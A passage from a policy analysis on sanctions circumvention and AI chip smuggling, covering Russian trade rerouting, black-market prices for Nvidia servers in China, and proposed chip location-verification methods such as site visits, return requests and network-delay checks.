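However, these routes replaced little of what Russia had lost. The extra exports to the three countries, including the missing goods, came to only about 10% of the fall in direct exports of sanctioned goods, although the share was much higher for hundreds of products. Most of the replacement came from other suppliers. Ito finds that China, India, Turkey and the countries around the Caspian Sea offset about half of the EU's $20 billion reduction in 2022 and almost all of its further reduction in 2023.

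Researchers disagree about how much of this trade was in Western goods. Ito looked for products that a country both imported from the EU and exported to Russia, and found limited evidence of re-exports. That test would miss the trucks that vanished inside Russia, since they never produced a second export record. Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner's *Escaping Protectionism* used Russian customs records of individual shipments, which show where goods were made, and found substantial imports of Western goods through intermediary countries. Shipment records are the better evidence here. But the former Soviet states supplied only 3% of the goods critical to Russia's economy or arms industry, compared with China's 51%, according to EconPol's *Russia Circumventing Sanctions via CIS Countries and Turkey*.

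### What Russia pays

Figures in dollars exaggerate how much Russia has replaced, because it now pays more for the same goods. The Bank of Finland found that the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13%, according to Fortune (2025). The price per unit therefore doubled:

1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.02

Chinese prices for sanctioned goods as a whole rose by 87% for Russia, against 9% for other customers. Turkish prices for sanctioned goods rose by 25% to 55% more than those of other exports. The Bank of Finland paper *From sanctions to price surges* concludes that the sanctions limited Russia's access to these goods.

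Some of the increase may come from Russia buying better models, which also raises the unit price. But Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) report in *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology* that the premium on high-priority goods has kept growing. They work on a tracker from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, which, according to KSE Institute (2026), records prices without attributing them to any cause. The tracker relies on the export figures that Russia's trading partners publish, and some important transit countries publish none.

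Whether trade moves to new routes depends largely on the product. Crude oil is easy to redirect. After Western countries restricted Russian oil, about 1.8 million of the 2 million barrels a day that they stopped buying went to Asia and Oceania instead, according to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026). The paper assumes that only a minority of lost trade in specialised machinery and inputs recovers. AI chips, like specialised machinery, have few alternative suppliers. But a $500,000 server is small enough to send almost anywhere by air, so smugglers can reroute it far more easily than buyers can find another supplier.

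### Pressure on routes and on banks

The EU closed the disappearing-truck route in stages, banning the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023 and of industrial goods in June. Chupilkin and colleagues found that the extra exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan began to shrink from March 2023, and somewhat faster for dual-use goods. The bans reduced this extra trade, but it was still large at the end of the year.

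Later changes look more like trade moving to new routes. The Caspian Post's *How Russia Uses the South Caucasus to Circumvent Sanctions* reports that the Armenian route almost stopped in 2025 as Armenia moved closer to the United States, while Georgia remained one of the main corridors. Exports of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia rose in the same year, according to the newspaper's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade*. Neither article shows that the same brokers moved from one country to another.

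The EU has also tried to use its own exporters to control every route. Since March 2024 they have had to write a "no re-export to Russia" clause into contracts for the most sensitive goods, unless the buyer is in a listed partner country. A broker who intends to break the promise can sign it as easily as an end-user certificate. B4Ukraine's *EU Technology Trade Sanctions on Russia* criticizes the wider EU rules for requiring prosecutors to prove a high level of knowledge and for giving exporters few duties to investigate, weaknesses that the chip controls share. It reports many investigations but few prosecutions.

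The American threat against foreign banks had clearer effects. On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order letting the Treasury cut foreign banks off from the American financial system for handling significant transactions for Russia's arms industry. Most American rules on resale require knowledge, but Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) explains that this one could punish a bank for acting "knowingly or unknowingly". Such penalties on foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party are called secondary sanctions. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, banks in Turkey, China, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia reportedly began to delay or refuse payments linked to Russia.

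The blog Moneyness (2024) argued that the order would limit rerouting, because brokers in different countries all need banks and the banks all fear losing access to dollars. According to bne IntelliNews' *Indications grow Turkey-Russia trade hit by tightened US sanctions*, Turkey's electronics exports to Russia were 48.8% lower in January 2024 than a year earlier, and its machinery exports were 23.9% lower. The Financial Times calculated in *Turkey’s trade with Russia drops after US pressure* (2024) that total Turkish exports to Russia fell by a third in the first quarter, to $2.1 billion.

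These are only comparisons with the year before, so other causes may have contributed. Chupilkin and colleagues provide stronger evidence that banks matter. They found much less rerouting of products whose sellers usually depend on trade finance (bank loans and guarantees for shipments). The order also hurt trade it was not meant to affect. Turkey's exports of fresh fruit and vegetables to Russia fell by 20.4% in the same January, presumably because cautious banks refused more payments than the order required.

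A similar threat could work for chips, since a front company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on servers has to pay through a bank. But banks would probably react as they did in Turkey and also refuse to serve honest cloud companies in Malaysia or Singapore.

### How chip smugglers have adapted

After the first chip controls in 2022, couriers sometimes carried small quantities of chips into China by hand. By April 2024 a Shenzhen trader was arranging a single $103 million shipment from Hong Kong, according to New York Times reporting in Deccan Herald's *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*. A year later traders were selling whole servers, which they bought through foreign-registered companies from firms in Malaysia, Vietnam and Taiwan, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in Mint's *Chinese buyers are ordering Nvidia’s newest AI chips, defying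 US curbs*. Those firms kept part of each order and resold the rest.

Vietnam is on that list even though exports of these chips to Vietnam had needed an American licence since October 2023. The licence requirement did not close the route, though it may have made it smaller. Overall smuggling grew in the meantime, and Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to the stricter rules, which left Chinese companies with fewer chips they could buy legally.

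Some buyers stopped importing hardware and rented it abroad instead. PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up* describes how the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought about $100 million of servers after signing up a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, as the client. Lawyers told the Wall Street Journal that the deal complied with the rules at the time.

Chinese restrictions also shift buyers to other channels. When Beijing held up H200s that Washington had approved, some companies reportedly turned to the black market for better chips (Tom's Hardware, 2026). China has become a transit state itself. One Shenzhen trader told The Washington Post that his customers include Russians and Iranians, who are also barred from buying the chips (Tom's Hardware, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*).

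### The price of a smuggled server

If smugglers could always switch routes cheaply, this enforcement would not have raised prices in China much. In 2024, renting a server with eight A100s cost about $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States, according to a Financial Times report cited by GZERO Media. Those prices suggested that the controls had little effect. By 2026 that had changed, as the table shows for a server with eight B300s, Nvidia's best Blackwell chip.

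| Date | Price in China | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $560,000) | |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | Super Micro charges in March |
| Mid-2026 | More than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | Tighter checks in Taiwan and Malaysia; Chinese customs freeze on the H200 |
| Around September 2026 | $2 million | |
| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | Nvidia limits its cloud partners' Chinese business |
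| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | November rule in force; Nvidia reportedly halts shipments to four countries |

The figures up to April come from Reuters reporting in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The mid-2026 price comes from Financial Times interviews summarised in OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*. A Shenzhen trader gave The Washington Post the September price, according to The Insider's *WP*. Downing (2026) reported the November price in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The latest price comes from South China Morning Post interviews with three resellers, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026).

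Prices rose sharply soon after the Super Micro charges, which fits the model with limited capacity. Company-1 accounts for half of the computing power on Epoch's list of cases, so losing its route would have left a large gap that other brokers could not quickly fill. Reuters' sources said the smuggling crackdown had dried up supply, but they also mentioned strong demand from Chinese technology companies.

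The November rule cannot explain most of the increase. More than nine-tenths of it had happened by 9 November, a week before BIS announced the rule, although some buyers may have seen tighter controls coming.

Part of the price rise is also worldwide. Reuters put the American price of a B300 server at about $550,000 in April. By December, third-party sellers in the United States were asking $770,000 to $1.2 million. By these figures, the Chinese price rose from 1.8 times the American price to between 2.5 and 4 times. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gives a lower American price of $500,000 to $600,000, which would make the Chinese price five or six times as high.

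Freight and false papers do not cost $2 million a server. Most of the markup must therefore be profit for whoever still has a working route, or compensation for the risk of losing the goods or going to prison. That is bad news for enforcement in the longer run. A smuggler who pays $550,000 for a server and sells it for $3 million could lose four in five to customs and still cover the cost of buying them:

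1 − ($550,000 ÷ $3,000,000) ≈ 82%

No customs service comes close to that rate, so the price itself will draw new brokers into the trade.

Prices are a less certain guide to how many chips still get through. With steady demand and an elasticity of −1.5, a price rise from $560,000 to $3 million would imply a 92% fall in sales. But demand was not steady, because companies that could no longer rent chips abroad started looking for them at home. These are also asking prices, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports warnings that many online sellers are middlemen or scammers.

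Other signs do point to a real shortage. In 2024 one Shenzhen vendor offered delivery in two weeks. By December 2026 delivery could take several weeks or longer, and one reseller said B300 servers had long been unavailable to buy or rent. Buyers have turned to older hardware, and the price of a server with five-year-old A100s roughly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026, to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000), according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. If smugglers were still bringing in plenty of B300s, few people would pay that much for an A100.

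### Surplus chips outside China

Rental prices are the clearest evidence of the November rule's effect. In China the price of renting a B300 rose by nearly 10% from mid-November, according to one reseller. Outside China it fell by about 7%, from $7.72 an hour in late October to $7.19 in late November, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. Companies that had bought chips to rent to Chinese customers now needed other customers. The opposite price movements suggest that the rule has separated the two markets, at least for the few weeks on record.

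The rule has also created a new source of supply for smugglers. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that Jack Duhamel, who runs GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, linked a surge in B300 listings directly to the rule. Some of the offers involve thousands of chips. A trader quoted by Hindustan Times expects China's current supply to run out within two or three months, after which it will be very hard to bring in more. The trader may be underestimating how hard brokers will try, because a server that costs less than $1.2 million on one side of a border costs $3 million on the other.

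These second-hand sales weaken the argument for controlling the trade through Nvidia. A broker who buys a used B300 from a struggling data centre in Jakarta deals with neither Nvidia nor the server builder, and no supplier has a reason to ask where the chip is going.

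## Can anyone see where a resold chip is?

If someone could tell when a resold chip left for China, suppliers, recipients and transit states would all be easier to hold to account. BIS could ask a supplier why it was still selling to a customer whose chips had gone to China, blacklist that customer before the next shipment, or give Malaysian customs officers an address to visit. People disagree about whether anyone can track a chip after resale, what tracking would cost and who should do it.

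They also disagree about whether tracking chips is worth the trouble. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), Autumn Dorsey, then an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, wrote of advanced chips that "we have no idea where they go". According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, Nvidia calls smuggling a "nonfactor" and says the diversion found in recent court cases was tiny compared with China's own computing power. Epoch AI, by contrast, estimated that alleged smuggling had added about a quarter to China's legal and domestic supply.

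### Finding chips by luck

The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that BIS now looks for diversion in trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks on buyers abroad. These sources have led to indictments, but two discoveries in late 2026 came from outsiders who found, by chance, data that the chips' owners had left publicly accessible.

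Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* reports that a local firm pledged a Gigabyte rack in Shanghai as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), and that Chinese filings listed the rack's serial numbers. Bloomberg reported the discovery on 27 November. Three days later, about a year after delivery, Gigabyte traced the rack to its Malaysian customer. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte believed it had sent the customer small quantities of additional equipment in the meantime, and that no American or Taiwanese investigator had contacted the company.

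Chinese loan records may be worth searching regularly. Reuters found up to $270 million of AI equipment in central bank records of borrowing by companies linked to Alice Huang, much of it listed at the same data centre. Borrowers could start leaving serial numbers out of these records now that the press has used them, although lenders want to know exactly what they can seize.

Lava, a security firm, made the other discovery in October 2026. It found 4,724 Nvidia chips, 374 of them Blackwells, through monitoring software that their owners had left open to the internet at addresses in China. Lava warned that these addresses do not prove the chips are in China, because a machine elsewhere can route its traffic through China.

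### Papers, visits and cameras

A government that wants to find chips deliberately has several methods to choose from. Avellar and Grunewald compare six that they think could be in use within about a year:

| Method | Effectiveness | Access required | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Not invasive | Sellers and buyers can forge papers |
| Visiting the site | High | Invasive | Visits are slow and expensive |
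| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | AI can generate false footage |
| Live video tour led by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | The owner's staff hold the camera |
| Asking for random chips back | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a register of who owns each chip |
| Timing a chip's replies | High | Not invasive | Works only when the chip is running and connected |

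The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement, not on tests. "High" means that even a state-backed buyer would find the method difficult to evade. "Medium" means that a sophisticated buyer could evade it, and "low" means that a moderately resourced buyer could.

A document check follows a random sample of chips through licences, invoices, transport papers and warehouse logs. A site visit compares the serial numbers on a sample of machines with the numbers on record. The record is the weak point of a visit, because BIS knows how many chips a buyer has ordered over time, but most owners don't have to keep a current inventory of each building. An inspector without an inventory can still notice that a site is far too small for the chips it supposedly holds.

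Avellar and Grunewald would have inspectors confirm the identity of the people who meet them and check that the equipment works, to guard against the kind of deception alleged in the Super Micro case. Even with these checks, an inspector who finds every declared chip in place in Kuala Lumpur learns nothing about chips that the owner never declared. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq, where their early inspections concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme.

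Auditors could check chips by video instead of travelling to the data centre. Nuclear inspectors already use sealed cameras that show signs of tampering, and a data centre could install something similar. Software can now fake convincing video in real time, so an auditor leading a live tour would ask staff to do things they could not have prepared for, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack.

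### Asking for a chip back

Random return requests need no inspector on site. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it likely that chips that arrive on time were already in the country. BIS would check them and send them back.

The burden on an honest owner is small. Data centres already swap out faulty accelerators, at about 0.45% a year in one American study of 1,056 chips, and BIS could lend replacements while it held the originals.

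A few requests can reveal a large diversion. Suppose that the 50,000 Megaspeed processors in dispute had gone to China and BIS had asked for ten of the company's 136,000 at random:

Chance that one requested chip is still there: 86,000 ÷ 136,000 ≈ 63%

Chance that all ten are still there: 0.63^10 ≈ 1%

Megaspeed would almost certainly have failed if its missing processors had been diverted. If they were in a warehouse, as Nvidia said, it could have met all ten requests. Either result would have been more informative than a year of argument about inventories. The method is much weaker for small diversions. If an owner had sold 2% of its chips, ten requests would miss the sale about four times in five.

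BIS would first need a register of serial numbers and owners, which it could not keep up to date without help from resellers and foreign governments. Embassies would also need secure storage and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown think less of mail-in checks. They assessed whether each way of locating chips was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only site visits and timed replies met all four criteria. Mail-in checks failed on security. The two groups probably disagree less than it seems, because Avellar and Grunewald also worry that an owner might send a substitute. Switching on the returned chip and verifying its identity electronically would remove much of the doubt.

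### Timing a chip's reply

Recent AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that lets each one prove its identity. In a delay check, a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs the message with its key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long the reply took.

The check works because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre light covers about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds sets a maximum distance:

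10 milliseconds there and back = 5 milliseconds each way

0.005 seconds × 200,000 km per second = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay. (Radio signals travel through air at about 300,000 km per second, so an official who wanted to rule out every possibility would allow 1,500 km.)

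A chip's reply can be late for many reasons, but it can't arrive sooner than the distance allows, so a quick reply is far more informative than a slow one. Hong Kong is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal through fibre needs at least 25 milliseconds for the round trip. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km and cannot be in China. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km. It might be in Hong Kong, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network.

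Timing a chip's replies to several landmarks can give a rough estimate of its location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, puts the precision at between 10 and 1,000 km. An owner can also spoil the estimate by making the chip answer late. Delay checks are therefore much better at confirming that a chip is near a landmark than at finding a missing chip. Satellite positioning is accurate to a few metres, but it works poorly inside a data centre and is easy to fake.

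Export controls mostly depend on showing that a chip is not in China, which is easier than finding where it is. This takes landmark servers close to the chips, especially near the border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from Chinese territory, so a chip there would have to reply to a landmark server in the city within about 1.4 milliseconds to show it is not in China.

The check is most vulnerable to a faked chip identity or a landmark that reports false results. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead, a method that was up to 100% accurate in small tests. IAPS thinks that moderately or highly skilled opponents could still manipulate a delay check, so the "high" rating looks generous when a state backs the buyer. The Foundation for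 American Innovation, in *The Chip Security Act*, accepts that software is weaker than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips at once.

### When a chip does not answer

A chip cannot respond to a delay check while it is in a crate or warehouse, or if a Chinese buyer keeps it off the internet. The check would therefore usually show only that a chip sold to a Malaysian company had never responded from Malaysia, not that it was in Shanghai. An enforcement rule would need to set a deadline for the first response after delivery and require a visit to any buyer whose chips missed it. If prosecutors are right about Company-1, most of its servers would have missed such a deadline, giving BIS a reason to stop the next order.

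American officials have also secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments of AI chips to follow them in transit, according to a 2025 Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This method suits shipments that are already under suspicion.

The Georgetown team compared the cost of delay checks and site visits in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. The simulations rest on assumptions about how smugglers behave, but visits did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. The team still wants visits as a follow-up.

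Estimates of the cost of location verification vary, but all are low. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a basic system would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes that system as having several dozen landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. The landmark figure assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. At the top of that range, a year of landmarks would cost about as much as 44 of the H100 servers that Earthmade allegedly bought.

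Researchers used to disagree more about how long location verification would take. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years. Others said six months might be enough, since the chips already held the necessary keys. Nvidia has since settled most of the disagreement by releasing software that estimates a chip's location partly from network delays. The software reportedly supported Blackwell chips first, and an outside prototype worked on H100s. The A100s that smugglers still trade may be harder to cover.

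### Who would do the checking

BIS has the legal power to inspect but not enough staff to do it. Avellar and Grunewald describe its technology as outdated and consider the $450 million requested for fiscal 2027 too little. That request is for the whole agency, including the staff who process licences. At the revenue Nvidia forecast for the quarter to October 2026, it takes in $450 million in about nine hours.

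Licensing and inspection draw on the same budget. CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks at BIS could hold up American chip exports. The November 2026 rule has since added applications from five countries. Even with more money, BIS will need time to add trained inspectors.

Nvidia already requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify where the machines are and to accept inspections. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave these visits to local salespeople, who have an interest in making more sales. It also cites a New York Times report that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

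Independent auditors would have less to gain from a sale. The accredited firms that Avellar and Grunewald propose could visit sites and lead video tours as well as review suppliers' checks, though no such scheme exists yet. A scheme like this would let inspections grow with the trade, especially if exporters paid for them, but an auditor that depends on an exporter for its fees may not want to find problems. BIS could reduce this danger by choosing the auditor for each job and withdrawing accreditation from firms that miss obvious diversions.

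Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, is the furthest along. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Even if all of them were B200s, they would have made up only about 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Customers install the program themselves, and Nvidia does not automatically receive the location data, according to *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* in Tom's Hardware. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly made using the software a condition for becoming an official cloud partner in Southeast Asia. The wider requirement for foreign AI cloud companies, announced at the end of that month, is meant to let them show BIS auditors which chips they have and where.

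These requirements would have covered Megaspeed, but probably not a front company that bought servers from another manufacturer and never claimed to be a cloud provider. The Chip Security Act would apply to advanced chips exported to any buyer, but a July draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) let exporters choose between delay checks, site audits and, in some cases, a company's own certification. Certification is unreliable when the company's staff are part of the scheme, so the Act's effectiveness would depend heavily on which methods the Commerce Department accepts.

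In the most practical arrangement, chip designers would run the landmarks, auditors would visit sites whose chips had stopped responding, and BIS would reserve its few investigators for cases that remained suspicious.

### Security, privacy and foreign customers

Some security specialists oppose building any such feature into chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that hardly anyone adopted and that had a built-in way for the American government to read people's messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that a location check doesn't decrypt anything and that the bill doesn't require a kill switch to disable chips remotely.

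The reply is right about the difference from the Clipper chip, since a landmark needs only a signed answer and never receives the owner's data. But extra software carries risk. In October 2026 Lava disclosed a serious flaw that let outsiders crash one of Nvidia's monitoring tools. Nvidia fixed it, and a location check would need the same kind of maintenance for as long as the chips were in use.

The promise about kill switches may not last. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, plans to propose a stricter one next year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Under it, advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. This would make a smuggled chip much less useful, whereas a location check only shows that it is missing. It would also give foreign hospitals and banks good reason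 to fear that Washington could switch off their computers.

Privacy is a smaller problem. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that under the Chip Security Act, companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A delay check also reveals little beyond the country or region a chip is in.

That lack of detail weakens enforcement. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* points out that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. Checking for rental takes other evidence, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors use billing records and usage logs to work out how much computing each customer received. They rate this "medium", because a customer can spread its work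 over several providers, and such an audit is more intrusive than a delay check. The November 2026 rule has made these audits much more useful.

The last objection is that built-in controls could hurt sales. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether foreign buyers would still trust American technology that contains them, and Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, doubts that other countries would accept the risks. Beijing's suspicion of the H200 shows how quickly such fears can stop sales. IAPS argues that location checks could instead help trade by reducing the need for bans or licences covering whole countries.

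Whether buyers would accept location checks depends on what they get in return. If BIS waived its five-country licence for buyers whose chips regularly responded to a local landmark server, a Malaysian bank would probably welcome the check. A German bank that needs no licence would gain nothing from it and might look more seriously at other suppliers. BIS could exempt the German bank by requiring checks only in countries with a high risk of diversion, but smugglers would then have a reason to buy their servers in Germany.
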